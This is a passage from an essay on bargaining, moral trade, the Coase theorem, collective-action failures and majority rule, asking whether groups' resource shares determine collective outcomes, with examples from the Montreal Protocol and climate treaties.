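Carl Shulman has argued that people who want a happy civilisation could expand almost exactly as fast as locusts. Their spacecraft could travel at nearly the maximum speed, claim resources in the most distant galaxies within reach, and only then start to create worthwhile lives. Until then, the craft would just need to carry instructions for doing this later. Since a spacecraft would need a vast store of information anyway, Shulman suggests that the instructions might slow it by about one part in a trillion. It would fall a hundredth of a light year behind while the locusts travelled 10 billion light years.

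Because the universe is expanding, only galaxies within some billions of light years are reachable. The race therefore ends before such a small handicap matters, though it would eventually be decisive over an unlimited distance. In the example of the ten groups, this is like the other nine reinvesting everything until there is nothing left to invest in, after which their shares would stay the same.

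The argument assumes that people are willing to wait, because a group that wants its members to live well this century has to spend resources on them, which slows its growth. It also assumes that the instructions stay unchanged during the journey, which Shulman considers realistic because computers can compare copies and correct errors, and that the travellers can keep what they reach. Even if these assumptions hold, Shulman expects waste at the front, where the happy civilisation would at first use up resources for speed, just as the locusts do. He thinks it would stop once little remained to claim, well before the end.

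A group's ability to hold a distant star depends on whether space is *defence dominant*, meaning that whoever reaches resources first can protect them with a small fraction of them. Suppose an attacker needs 20 units to overcome each unit of defence. A group with 10 units can then protect them by spending half a unit on defence, because an attacker would have to spend 10 units to win the remaining 9.5. If an attacker needed only one unit to overcome each unit of defence, the group would have to spend 5 of its 10 units to protect the other 5.

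A reader who commented on Carlsmith's talk guessed that there is perhaps an 80 per cent chance that space favours defenders, since distant targets take a lot of time and resources to reach. On that estimate, letting locusts compete freely would lose only about 20 per cent of the future's value on average. The calculation assumes that locusts take nearly everything if defence is weak and almost nothing if it is strong. It also assumes that attackers want to gain more resources than they use up, which may not be true of locusts that enjoy war. Carlsmith was surprised at how confident people are about warfare in space.

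The same reader mentioned that strong defences might not protect against *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical process that would destroy everything it reached. If physics allows it, somebody with very few resources could start it, and the only protection would be to police every place where that might happen.

Strong defences also make it more valuable to reach a star first, because taking it from its first owner would require too many resources. The ten groups would use fewer resources to guard what they already have, but they might use up even more in the race for what nobody owns yet.

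## How bargaining and moral trade turn shares into collective outcomes

The ten groups could agree in advance how to divide what nobody owns yet, instead of racing for it. In the contest over the mineral deposit, agreeing to keep their ships at home and split the deposit equally would have saved them a total of 90 units, enough to pay many lawyers and inspectors to draft and monitor the agreement.

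The best argument that shares do give people a say over where society goes starts from gains like this one. Groups can split the cost of things none of them could buy alone, such as flood defences, and they can all promise to take precautions with a dangerous technology. Where they want different things, one group can pay another to give way, and the other will consider the offer because every group can use more resources.

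Even a minority can steer outcomes this way. Suppose seven groups want rapid technological change and three want it slow. Rapid change is worth 1 unit to each of the seven, and a slow pace is worth 3 units to each of the three. The three can then offer the seven 8 units in total to slow down. The seven receive 8 units for giving up something worth 7 to them, and the three get something worth 9 to them in return for 8, so all ten groups gain. But each of the three gives away about 2.7 units, which reduces its share from 10 per cent to about 7.3, so it can't make many such trades.

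### Cattle, crops and the Coase theorem

The classic version of this argument is in Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). His example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbouring farmer's land and ruin the crops. A third steer would destroy $3 worth of crops a year. Suppose it would earn the rancher only $2. If the law makes him pay for the damage, he won't keep it. If the law doesn't, the farmer can offer him $2.50 not to keep it, and he will accept. The herd has two steers either way, and the law affects only how much money the rancher and the farmer each end up with.

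Economists have turned this into the *Coase theorem*, which has dozens of versions, many of them inconsistent with each other. In *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, Medema (2020) gives a version that he considers provable. In this version, rational people who can make deals at no cost will use resources efficiently, whoever holds the rights to them at the start. They will also use the resources in the same way whoever starts with the rights, provided that becoming richer or poorer doesn't change how much people value the thing at issue and that everybody can afford to pay what it is worth to them.

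The second part is a problem for anyone using the theorem to argue that shares matter. If both conditions hold, the division of wealth doesn't affect the pace of change either. The ten groups settle on a slow pace because it is worth 9 units to some of them and rapid change is worth only 7 to the others, regardless of how much each group owns.

Shares start to matter when a group has too little to pay for the outcome it wants. If the three groups had only 2 units each, they could offer at most 6, and the other seven would refuse. Legal rights would then matter too. If the three could veto rapid change, they would turn down the 7 units the others would pay, and the pace would stay slow.

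Deals without transaction costs are also rare. People have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it, and Coase thought these costs often prevent deals that would otherwise go ahead. Medema's version of the Coase theorem also requires information to be free, so that everyone knows everything about everyone else. One critic pointed out that in such a world the neighbours would have settled the matter before any cattle got into the crops. Medema treats the theorem as a benchmark and says no real policy problem meets its conditions.

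Ten groups could probably come closer to the benchmark than a large population, because they form only 45 pairs, while a million people form about 500 billion. Coase suggested that when bargaining costs too much, it may be cheaper for one firm to own both farms or for the government to regulate.

Medema also discusses a bolder version, in which rational people reach an efficient result however much bargaining costs, because they stop only when further talks would cost more than they could gain. By that standard, the overfished lake is efficient if the two villages find it too expensive to negotiate. This claim is hard to refute, but it doesn't help the villages solve the overfishing.

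### What each side gets if talks fail

The Coase theorem doesn't settle how people divide the gains from a deal. The farmer could pay the rancher anything between $2 and $3, and Coase wrote that the amount would depend on how shrewdly they bargained. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) proposed an answer for two rational parties who are equally skilled at bargaining and know each other's preferences.

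Nash began with what a reasonable solution would have to look like. It should be efficient. Two parties in exactly the same position should gain equally. If some deals that the parties wouldn't have chosen anyway become unavailable, their choice shouldn't change. The result also shouldn't depend on the scale on which somebody measures satisfaction, just as a journey doesn't get longer when one measures it in miles. Nash proved that only one rule meets all these conditions, which is to choose the available outcome with the largest value of

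(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂).

Here *u*₁ is the first party's satisfaction with the deal and *d*₁ is its satisfaction if talks fail. For the second party, these are *u*₂ and *d*₂. A party's *fallback* is what it gets if talks fail.

In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 points and Jack gains 5, which gives a product of 60. The two gains aren't comparable, because Bill and Jack each rate the items on their own scale.

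When the parties can pay each other, and an extra unit of money matters equally to both, Nash's rule splits the gain from cooperation evenly. Suppose a group with 80 units and a group with 20 can gain 10 units by working together. Each gets 5, and the smaller group's share of the total rises from 20 per cent to 22.7. If satisfaction grows with the logarithm of wealth, as in the flood defence example, the larger group gets about 5.2 units and the smaller group 4.8, because the smaller group needs the money more and so is more eager to settle. Both divisions are much closer to equal than to the 80 to 20 ratio of the groups' starting resources.

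Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, model the haggling that Nash's rule leaves out. Two parties take turns making offers, and both dislike delay. If offers follow each other quickly, the more patient party gets the larger share of the gain. For example, if one party discounts the gain by 3 per cent for each month of delay and the other by 6 per cent, the first gets two thirds. A large fortune could help in such bargaining, because its owner can live on it during long talks.

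An outside offer improves a party's position only if it is worth more than the party would get by staying. If two equally patient parties are dividing 100 units, each gets about 50. An outside offer of 40 doesn't help, because the party would get less by leaving. An outside offer of 60 does, because the other side has to match it. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that taking turns making offers leads to nearly the same result as Nash's rule when the pressure to settle is very small, provided one chooses the right fallback. Predicting a bargain therefore requires knowing how the parties fare while they are still bargaining, as well as what they could get by leaving.

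### A bargain over the pace of change

Suppose that eight of the ten groups don't mind how fast technology changes and will accept whatever the other two agree. One of the two wants a pace of 10 and the other wants 0. If the pace is *z*, their satisfaction is

fast group: 100 − (10 − *z*)²

slow group: 100 − *z*².

Each gives 100 points to its own ideal and 0 to the other's. Both score a pace of 5 at 75, so they would rather compromise on that than toss a coin to decide whose ideal is carried out, which has an expected score of 50 for each.

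If talks fail, the two groups will stop trading with each other and quarrel over every new invention. Both rate that outcome at 16 points. They are in the same position, so Nash's rule sets the pace at 5.

Now the fast group's engineers work out how to make some machine parts that the group has always bought from the slow group. The discovery costs nothing and nobody's holdings change, but a break in trade would hurt the fast group much less, and it now rates that outcome at 52 points. At a pace of 5, the fast group would gain 23 points from a deal and the slow group 59, so the product of the two gains is 1,357. At a pace of 6, the gains are 32 and 48, and the product is 1,536, the highest available, so the pace goes up to 6. If the fast group's fallback improves again, to 76, the pace goes up to 7.

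| Fast group's fallback | Slow group's fallback | Agreed pace | Fast group's satisfaction | Slow group's satisfaction | Fast group's weight | Each group's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 5 | 75 | 75 | 50% | 10% |
| 52 | 16 | 6 | 84 | 64 | 60% | 10% |
| 76 | 16 | 7 | 91 | 51 | 70% | 10% |

The slow group keeps all its property, and its own fallback hasn't changed. It still gets much less from bargaining because the other side now has less to lose if talks break down.

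The weights in the table come from a general fact about efficient outcomes. As Diffractor (2022), in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, explains, any efficient outcome maximises some weighted sum of the parties' satisfaction, as long as the parties can also agree to lotteries. One can work out the weights from what a small change would do. At a pace of 7, speeding up slightly would raise the fast group's satisfaction at a rate of 6 points per unit of pace and lower the slow group's at a rate of 14. For 7 to be the best pace, these effects have to cancel out:

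6 × (fast group's weight) = 14 × (slow group's weight).

The fast group's weight is therefore 70 per cent and the slow group's 30 per cent, although the two are equally rich. A pace of 7 matched the groups' shares in the earlier case of seven groups against three, but here it matches only the fallbacks.

These weights depend on the rating scale. If the fast group used ratings from 0 to 200 instead of 0 to 100, its weight would fall relative to the slow group's, while the pace stayed the same. So the claim that each group's wishes count in proportion to its share has no definite meaning without a common scale, and there is no neutral way to choose one. The movement from 5 to 7 doesn't depend on the rating scale, because it is a change in what actually happens.

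Wealth usually improves a group's fallback, as a defender of share preservation can point out, and a group with 30 units could have built its own parts factory long before. But the connection is loose. If the fast group had 18 units and the slow group 2, and both still rated a breakdown at 16 points, the pace would be 5. In a model Sákovics helped develop, the agreement depends on how the conflict would end if the parties failed to agree. By that reasoning, a group that keeps its 10 units in warships may get more than one that keeps them in museums, and it could also gain by threatening to make a breakdown worse for the other side.

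### Trades between people with different moral views

So far the two groups have bargained only over the pace, on which they want opposite things. They can often do better by bargaining over several issues. Suppose they also disagree about a law that would apply to both. The slow group cares nine times as much about the pace as about the law, and the fast group cares nine times as much about the law as about the pace. If they meet halfway on both issues, and each group values a halfway outcome half as much as getting its way, each gets 50 per cent of what it wants. If the slow group decides the pace and the fast group decides the law, each gets 90 per cent.

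Such exchanges can work even when the disagreement is about right and wrong. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines moral trade as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views." In its main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, and Victoria gives the poor only about $100 a year. They agree that he will stop eating meat if she gives 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Paul gives up a convenience and gets several hundred dollars a year for the poor, while Victoria roughly doubles what she achieves for animals.

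Moral trade can also stop people from wasting resources on opposing each other. Ord imagines two colleagues who each plan to give $1,000 to a campaign, one for gun control and one against it. If the two campaigns would roughly cancel out, both colleagues would rather send the $2,000 to Oxfam. The trade still works if each thinks their own side spends money twice as well. Each then values the two donations together at $500 to their own side, so they should prefer the trade if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their campaign.

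Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) suggests that in larger conflicts, too, parties with different values may expect to gain more from compromising than from fighting for everything. If two equally strong sides fight over 100 units and use up 20 of them, each has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, or 40 on average. If they divide the 100 units evenly without fighting, each gets 50 for certain.

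Yet Ord finds strikingly little trade of this kind. Legislators do exchange votes, and in the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped voters in different states do the same. A Ralph Nader supporter in a closely contested state could vote for Al Gore, and in exchange a Gore supporter in a safe state would vote for Nader. In 2012 another website planned to cancel out donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity, but it closed before any trades took place, probably because of doubts about election law.

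Ord thinks the main obstacle is trust. Victoria needs to know that Paul has stopped eating meat, but she can't check every meal. Ord calls this *factual trust*. People can improve it by showing each other receipts, renewing the deal every year, or depositing money that they lose if they cheat.

*Counterfactual trust* is harder to establish. Victoria also needs to know that Paul wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, because otherwise the trade gains her nothing. Paul may not know this himself, and no contract can settle it. Short agreements between friends reduce the problem, since friends can often believe each other about what they had planned to do. Large groups that distrust each other can't rely on this. If one of the ten groups pays another not to build a factory, it can check every year that the site is empty, but it can't check whether the other group would otherwise have built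 there.

Moral trade may encourage people to behave worse. Someone might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Ord expects this to reduce the benefits of moral trade without making it harmful overall, because people would stop making offers that backfired. He also grants that people outside a trade may think it made the world worse. For example, if the fast and slow groups settle the pace and the law between them, the other eight may dislike the law.

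### Could trade lead to a very good future?

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask how far such trades could go. They think a future close to the best possible is a narrow target, and doubt that most people will ever agree on what it looks like, even with superintelligent advisers. They are more hopeful that a minority will aim at the right target and trade with everyone else. In their account, that minority could be as small as one person in a million, with people weighted by their power.

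In one example, most people would be happy with a pleasant, common-sense utopia, while a minority wants as much wellbeing in the universe as possible. The majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other reachable galaxies. Both get nearly everything they want. The minority ends up with far more than its original share because the majority has little use for distant galaxies.

People can also trade because some want resources soon and others can wait. Two groups may also be able to use the same resources for both their aims. If one values bliss and the other wisdom, they could create a society whose members are blissful and wise. If each side considers that society 80 per cent as good as its ideal, both would prefer it to dividing the resources in half.

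The hope for moral trade depends on people wanting sufficiently different things. If two groups both value the thousandth galaxy as much as the first, neither will give one up without getting a lot in return, and if they also disagree about what to fill the galaxies with, they may have nothing to trade. Forethought's example is two people who worship different gods. Either could make a better deal with an environmentalist than with the other believer, even though the two believers seem to have more in common.

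Great wealth might make this problem more common. People who have everything they need may spend the rest on whichever desire they can never satisfy, which could be a desire for more shrines to themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires now give away about 6 per cent of the income their fortunes could earn. The timing of the bargain therefore matters, because people who bargain before they are rich may settle for a comfortable life and leave the galaxies to others, but might want galaxies as well once they are rich.

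The essay names further conditions. People must be able to rely on contracts, which very capable AI might help guarantee. Threats must not be profitable, and a majority must not simply ban what a minority values. Power must also be spread widely enough that someone who holds the best moral view has some of it. Even then, the result depends on how the parties divide power and on what would happen without an agreement, as it does for the fast and slow groups.

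MacAskill used to think that, if humanity survived, the future would on average have less than 1 per cent of its potential value. Arguments like these raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent. That is a large increase, but it does not amount to a prediction that trade will bring people what they want.

Galaxies are also unusually easy to trade, because people can divide them. Ten groups on one planet can't each have their own climate. They would have to trade one shared matter for another, as with the pace and the law, or pay each other.

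### The Montreal Protocol

Some countries paid others to help protect the ozone layer, which shields everyone from ultraviolet light. The rich countries that used most of the ozone-damaging gases signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. China and India used little of these gases, but they expected hundreds of millions of people to buy a first refrigerator, so they stayed out.

In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to create a fund through which rich countries pay the extra cost of using substitutes in poorer countries. Its first budget was $160 million over three years, with a further $80 million if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since provided more than $4 billion. The treaty also gives poorer countries longer to phase out the gases.

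China and India held only a small part of the world's wealth, but the other countries couldn't protect the ozone layer without them. If talks had failed, the two could have kept using cheap ozone-depleting gases while everybody bore the damage. They got better terms because of that fallback, and more wealth wouldn't have added much to their bargaining power.

Under the trade sanctions that Barrett emphasised, treaty members stopped trading with non-members in the gases and in some products that contained them. A non-member kept all its property but lost suppliers and customers. The sanctions therefore had the opposite effect to the fast group's new parts, because they made one side's fallback worse rather than better.

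The results are unusually easy to measure. Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty, and countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-damaging gases it controls. In 2022 the treaty's scientific advisers expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Air measurements have also exposed cheating. Emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, rose after 2012, and researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the researchers published their findings.

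The countries that negotiated the treaty had some luck. A small number of companies made most of the gases, and several of them expected to sell the substitutes. The American government also estimated that the United States would gain from cutting its own use even if no other country did, mainly through fewer cases of skin cancer. So one of the largest users had good reason to start without waiting for a deal, while neither village on the lake has such a reason to hold back alone.

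## Why bargains fail, and what majorities can impose instead

The two villages on the lake would each catch 4 tonnes instead of 2 if they agreed to fish lightly. People often miss gains this obvious, and economists and political scientists have identified several reasons, few of which depend on the size of anyone's share.

### Bluffing about what a deal is worth

Suppose one group owns a bay and another wants it for a harbour. The bay is worth between 0 and 6 units to each group, with every value equally likely, and each group knows only its own value. A sale could benefit both whenever the buyer values the bay more than the seller does. But the seller overstates what the bay is worth to it in the hope of a higher price, and the buyer understates what it is worth to them in the hope of a lower one, so they sometimes miss such a sale.

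Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that under any bargaining procedure, some worthwhile sales will fall through as long as the buyer's and seller's ranges of possible values overlap, neither side has to accept a deal it expects to lose from, and no outsider adds money.

For the bay, a simple procedure does at least as well on average as any other. Both groups write down a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. A seller who values the bay at *v* does best to ask for ⅔*v* + 1.5, and a buyer who values it at *w* does best to offer ⅔*w* + 0.5. If the seller values the bay at 3 units and the buyer at 4.2, the seller asks for 3.5 and the buyer offers 3.3, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 1.2 units.

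With these strategies, the groups trade only if the bay is worth at least 1.5 units more to the buyer than to the seller. About 44 per cent of the worthwhile sales fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the groups lose only about 16 per cent of the possible gain. To make every worthwhile sale happen, an outsider would have to pay the groups at least 1 unit, which equals their average gain from efficient trade.

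With two parties, then, the damage is modest and sometimes zero. For example, if the bay is worth either 1 or 4 units to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale.

The stakes are higher when the alternative to a deal is war. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* describes the talks between Russia and Japan before they went to war in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, so they made no serious concessions. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even, and Japan knew much better than Russia how good its army had become. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan would have made winning harder by explaining how it planned to win.

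### When everybody has to agree

Private information does much more damage when many parties share a good. Suppose a sea wall costs 1.5 units for each group that lives behind it. Each group values the wall at 3 units or 1, with equal probability, and again knows only its own value. No group has to join a scheme it expects to lose from.

Two groups can manage this. If both say 3, they pay 1.5 each. If one says 3 and the other says 1, the first pays 2 and the second pays 1. If both say 1, they don't build. A group that values the wall at 3 could save money by saying 1, but half the time the wall wouldn't get built, so it does better by being honest.

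With a hundred groups, one group's answer hardly ever decides whether the wall is built. Each group that values the wall at 3 is therefore tempted to say 1, and it won't answer honestly if a scheme charges it much more than 1 for doing so. The wall costs 1.5 per group, so the scheme can't raise enough to pay for it.

| Groups that must agree | Chance that the wall is worth building | Chance that the best voluntary scheme builds it |
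|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 95% | 49% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 1.6% |

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) proved the general result in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*. If everyone must agree and people's values are private and independent, the chance that the group approves an efficient proposal falls to zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everybody knows the proposal should be approved.

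Whether a large group can fund a shared good voluntarily depends on how the cost grows with population. Xi and Xie (2021), in *Strength in Numbers*, found that the most a voluntary scheme can collect grows only with the square root of the population when some people may not value the good at all. A hundred times as many people would pay only ten times as much. That would not keep up with the cost of a sea wall whose length grows with the town, but a large enough population could cover a fixed cost, such as designing a vaccine. Large populations can therefore fund some shared goods more easily than small ones.

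The problem also arises when the supplier is cautious. In *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, Kambhampati (2026) studied a profit-seeking firm that guards against the worst cases. If the cost per person stays constant as the population grows, the firm is likely to provide the good only when nearly everybody values it highly.

The assumption that people's values are independent also matters. When scientists discovered what certain gases do to the ozone layer, governments everywhere had the same evidence about what protection was worth. Xi and Xie note that somebody who knows how people's values are related can in principle design a scheme that works.

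### Staying away from the talks

Suppose instead that no group has private information. A storm-warning station costs 10 units and would be worth 3 to each of the ten groups. If all ten meet, they will build it, and each will pay 1 unit for a net gain of 2. But if one group skips the meeting, the other nine will build the station anyway, and the absent group gains 3 because it pays nothing.

Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that economists had overlooked the first step of truly voluntary bargaining, in which people decide separately whether to take part. Only those who take part can then strike a deal. The Coase theorem, which holds that costless bargaining leads to an efficient result, does not address who takes part.

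The station is worth 12 units to any four groups together, so four are enough to make it worthwhile. Those four would each gain only half a unit after paying 2.5, while the six that stayed at home would each gain 3, so every group would prefer to be one of the six. If the groups can't settle in advance who will go, and each goes with the same probability, that probability is about 13 per cent. Four or more then turn up only about 3 per cent of the time.

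Dixit and Olson found that outcomes in their model range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient, and that even very small transaction costs can prevent the efficient outcome. When Hong and Lim (2016) ran the game as an experiment, participants fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the theory predicted, particularly in larger groups.

Being able to exclude people doesn't always help. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) describes two families on an island who both want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, so if they share the cost, each gains 8. If one family refuses to discuss it, the other will buy a cheaper cable for 25, worth 20 to each family, and sell its neighbour access for 10. The family that refused then gains 10 instead of 8, while the buyer gains 5, and both have a worse cable.

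The example may overstate the problem. In the published version of the work, *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen conclude that two parties reach efficient results even if participation is voluntary, and that failures require at least three parties. Bargaining among the ten groups can therefore still fail.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Groups that negotiate honestly may still be unable to trust each other. Suppose two equally rich groups dispute a valley that will yield 1 unit a year for ten years. If they fight this year, the older power has a 70 per cent chance of winning. Its rival is arming quickly, so from next year the odds will be reversed. Each side loses 1 unit if they go to war, and the winner keeps the valley.

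If the older power fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 units. If it waits, the most it can get this year is the valley's whole yield, 1 unit. After that, the rival only has to offer what the older power could expect from a war it would probably lose, which is 0.3 × 9 − 1 = 1.7 units. Waiting is worth at most 2.7 units, so the older power attacks.

The rival expects only 2 units from the war, so both sides would have done better with a promise to divide the ten years' yield 6.5 to 3.5. But the rival would have no reason to keep that promise once it was strong. In Fearon's account, a bargain can fail this way even if neither state is greedy and each understands the other perfectly, because no authority above states can enforce it.

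Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that one mechanism links several kinds of broken bargain, including preventive war and pre-emptive attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to states that expect a rival to build AI far more capable than people. If that AI would give the rival overwhelming power, other states would have little reason to trust its promise to use the AI gently, and attacking first might look safer.

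Fearon points out that a rising state can reassure others by giving up some of its new strength. The same difficulty arises outside war, in the bargain over the pace of technological change. The fast group might promise to keep to a pace of 5, but it would want to renegotiate after learning to make its own machine parts. If the slow group expected this, it might cut off trade first.

The economist Daron Acemoglu made a similar argument about rulers in a 2003 article, *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* Suppose a dictator makes 10 units a year from a policy that costs his people 30. They would willingly pay him 15 a year to step down. But once he leaves, they have no reason to keep paying, and if they pay him in advance, he has no reason to leave. A court could enforce such a contract between two companies, but here whoever holds power controls the courts.

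Modest improvements in trust may not help much. *The Political Coase Theorem* (Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas, 2014) reports an experiment that varied how firmly participants could bind themselves. Participants with little ability to commit cooperated more than the model predicted, while those with a lot cooperated less. Only large increases in the ability to commit significantly raised participants' combined gains.

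### Threats that a majority cannot copy

A group may also gain by threatening to make everyone worse off. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano gives the example of a minority with 1 per cent of the world's resources that threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half.

The other 99 per cent can't use this strategy in return. As a bloc, they could gain at most 1 unit by threatening destruction, and they would risk 99. If they split into groups as small as the minority, each group could make the same demand, but a hundred groups can't each have half. The minority's small share makes its threat easier to believe, because it would lose only 1 unit in the catastrophe.

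A majority that cares only about its expected holdings should refuse if it thinks the chance of destruction is below about 49 per cent. Giving in leaves it with 50 units, while refusing leaves it with 99 if the minority doesn't carry out its threat and nothing if it does. Giving in would also encourage the next threat. But a majority that regards extinction as far worse than losing half its wealth might give in at a much lower risk.

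Wei Dai invented a game that shows how fear of ruin alone can settle a contest. At most one of two players, A and B, can win. Each values its own victory at 3 and mutual ruin at 0. A values a victory for B at 2, but B values a victory for A at 0, the same as ruin.

A moves first and can press a button, surrender, or pass. If A presses the button, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and otherwise both are ruined. If A surrenders, B wins. If A passes, B gets the same choices with the same odds. If B passes too, a fair coin decides the winner.

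To find out what A should do, start with B's turn. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so B will press. A can therefore expect the following:

- If A presses, it gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.
- If A passes, B presses, and A gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.
- If A surrenders, it gets 2.

A surrenders and nobody presses the button. The result is efficient, but B gets everything it wants even though both players had the same options. The result would be completely different if the players viewed each other's victory differently.

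| A's value for B's victory | B's value for A's victory | What happens | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | A surrenders | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | Both pass and toss a coin | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0 | A presses, with a 40% chance of ruin | 1.8 | 0 |

What A and B own doesn't affect the outcome of this game. A would give way even if it held 90 of the 100 units, because it is the one that cares about avoiding ruin. The strategy-stealing assumption fails here because the total isn't fixed, so A can't protect itself by copying B. A defender of the assumption can fairly reply that few people think a rival's success is as bad as the end of the world. When neither side thinks so, as in the second row, both do well.

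### Climate agreements

Climate change combines several of these obstacles. Even the wealthy countries that had limits under the Kyoto Protocol could leave it. Canada was far above its limit when it announced in 2011 that it would withdraw, and it faced no penalty. By the treaty's second period, the countries with limits produced only about 15 per cent of the world's emissions.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 got nearly every country to join by requiring less of them. Each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States, which produces about an eighth of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, left in January 2026. Global emissions from those fuels rose from roughly 35 billion tonnes in 2015 to roughly 38 billion in 2025. They might have risen faster without the agreement, but it has achieved nothing like the Montreal Protocol's near-total phase-out of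 ozone-depleting chemicals.

Members of the Montreal Protocol had cheap substitutes and could use trade sanctions. Fossil fuels, however, still provide about four fifths of the world's energy, and a country that stopped trading with every large emitter would do itself great harm.

Experiments with smaller stakes suggest the same. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010), participants could form coalitions that bound their members to contribute. Few people joined when members had to do whatever was best for the coalition as a whole. Contrary to the theory, asking for less didn't attract more members. It helped to let each member propose a minimum contribution and bind everyone to the lowest proposal. Dannenberg and colleagues conclude that people's willingness to accept an agreement depends on how they arrive at its terms.

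The European Union has done much better than the world as a whole. It has capped emissions from power stations and large factories since 2005, and by 2024 they had fallen by about half. Its members didn't all have to agree to each step. Other governments outvoted Poland on a reform that made the cap more effective, and when Poland sued, it lost.

### What a majority can impose

A majority that can pass binding laws doesn't need everyone's consent. Suppose any six of the ten groups can set taxes, and they vote to take 5 units from every group for flood defences. The groups get the efficient 50 units of defences instead of the 9.1 they would pay for separately. No group can opt out and let the others pay, and each group's share is still a tenth.

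Compulsion also avoids the problem of private information. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that earlier economists had found procedures that led people to report honestly and produced efficient outcomes, but some people could expect to lose by taking part. A government can require them to take part. For the sea wall with a hundred groups, it can charge each group 1.5 units without asking how much that group values the wall. About half the groups gain 1.5 units and the rest lose 0.5. Dixit and Olson likewise found that a kind of coercion could restore efficiency in their model.

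Majorities can tax, but they can also steer outcomes in the strict sense by forbidding things. Six groups could ban dangerous experiments or limit the pace of technological change. They could also seize a doomsday weapon before its owner used it to make demands, which is safer than waiting for a threat and then deciding how to respond.

Holdings need not matter when each group has one vote. Six groups with 1 unit each can outvote four that own the other 94. But their power lasts only as long as somebody enforces the law. If the four rich groups own all the drones and the police won't act against them, they can ignore the vote. Whether the six can steer outcomes then depends on who controls force, which neither the votes nor the division of wealth determines.

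A power to tax also weakens the guarantee that every group keeps its share. *The Coase Theorem and the Theory of the State* argues that governments that can act without unanimous agreement openly change property rights. If six of the ten groups can take 5 units from everybody for a sea wall, they might also take all 10 from each of the other four. A constitution could require the same tax rate for everyone, but people would have to defend that rule.

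### Who controls the majority

Majorities can also choose badly. Seven groups that mildly prefer rapid technological change can outvote three that care much more about a slow pace. Where buying votes is illegal, the three may have no way to show how much they care.

Where people can buy votes, they may have to pay very little. Suppose one group wants a law that would bring it 4 units and leave each of the other nine groups 1 unit worse off. It offers each of the nine 0.01 units for voting yes, or 1.1 units if that group's vote decides the result. Each group is better off voting yes whatever it expects the others to do. All nine vote yes, so no single vote decides the result. The sponsor pays 0.09 units in total, and the nine groups lose 9 units before counting these payments. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó analysed offers of this kind in 2007. They work only if the buyer can see how people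 vote, which is a good argument for secret ballots.

Legislators usually vote in public, and interest groups have legal ways to reward them. Holcombe (2018) describes how some people use the political system to gain at others' expense, while high transaction costs keep those who lose from bargaining for something better. A subsidy that costs each of a million taxpayers a dollar can be worth a great deal to the company that receives it, but very few taxpayers will spend a day fighting it. Transaction costs make it hard for a million people to monitor their government, just as they make it hard for them to reach a voluntary bargain.

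The officials who collect the money may keep it for themselves. In the model in *Public Good Provision with a Governor* (2022), citizens pay into a common fund, and audits catch some of those who don't. A governor then decides how much to spend on the shared good and keeps the rest. She limits how much she keeps because providing less than she thinks people expect damages her reputation. This seems to imply that she can keep more when citizens have learned to expect very little.

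### Where compulsion stops

No international vote can make the United States or China pay for the world's flood defences. Even if the countries that want a limit on something have most of the world's people and wealth, they can't force a large country to comply. Climate treaties therefore depend on countries choosing to join, whereas a national government can tax people without their individual consent.

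The European Union is only a partial exception. Its members agreed by treaty to let the others outvote them on many matters, and a member that finds this intolerable can leave, as Britain did. Trade sanctions can put pressure on a small outsider at fairly low cost, but they may do more harm to the countries imposing them when the target supplies half the world's chips.

### Pledges that depend on other pledges

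An *assurance contract* falls between voluntary giving and compulsion. People promise to contribute on the condition that enough others do the same. Nobody has to sign, but those who do are bound once the contract takes effect.

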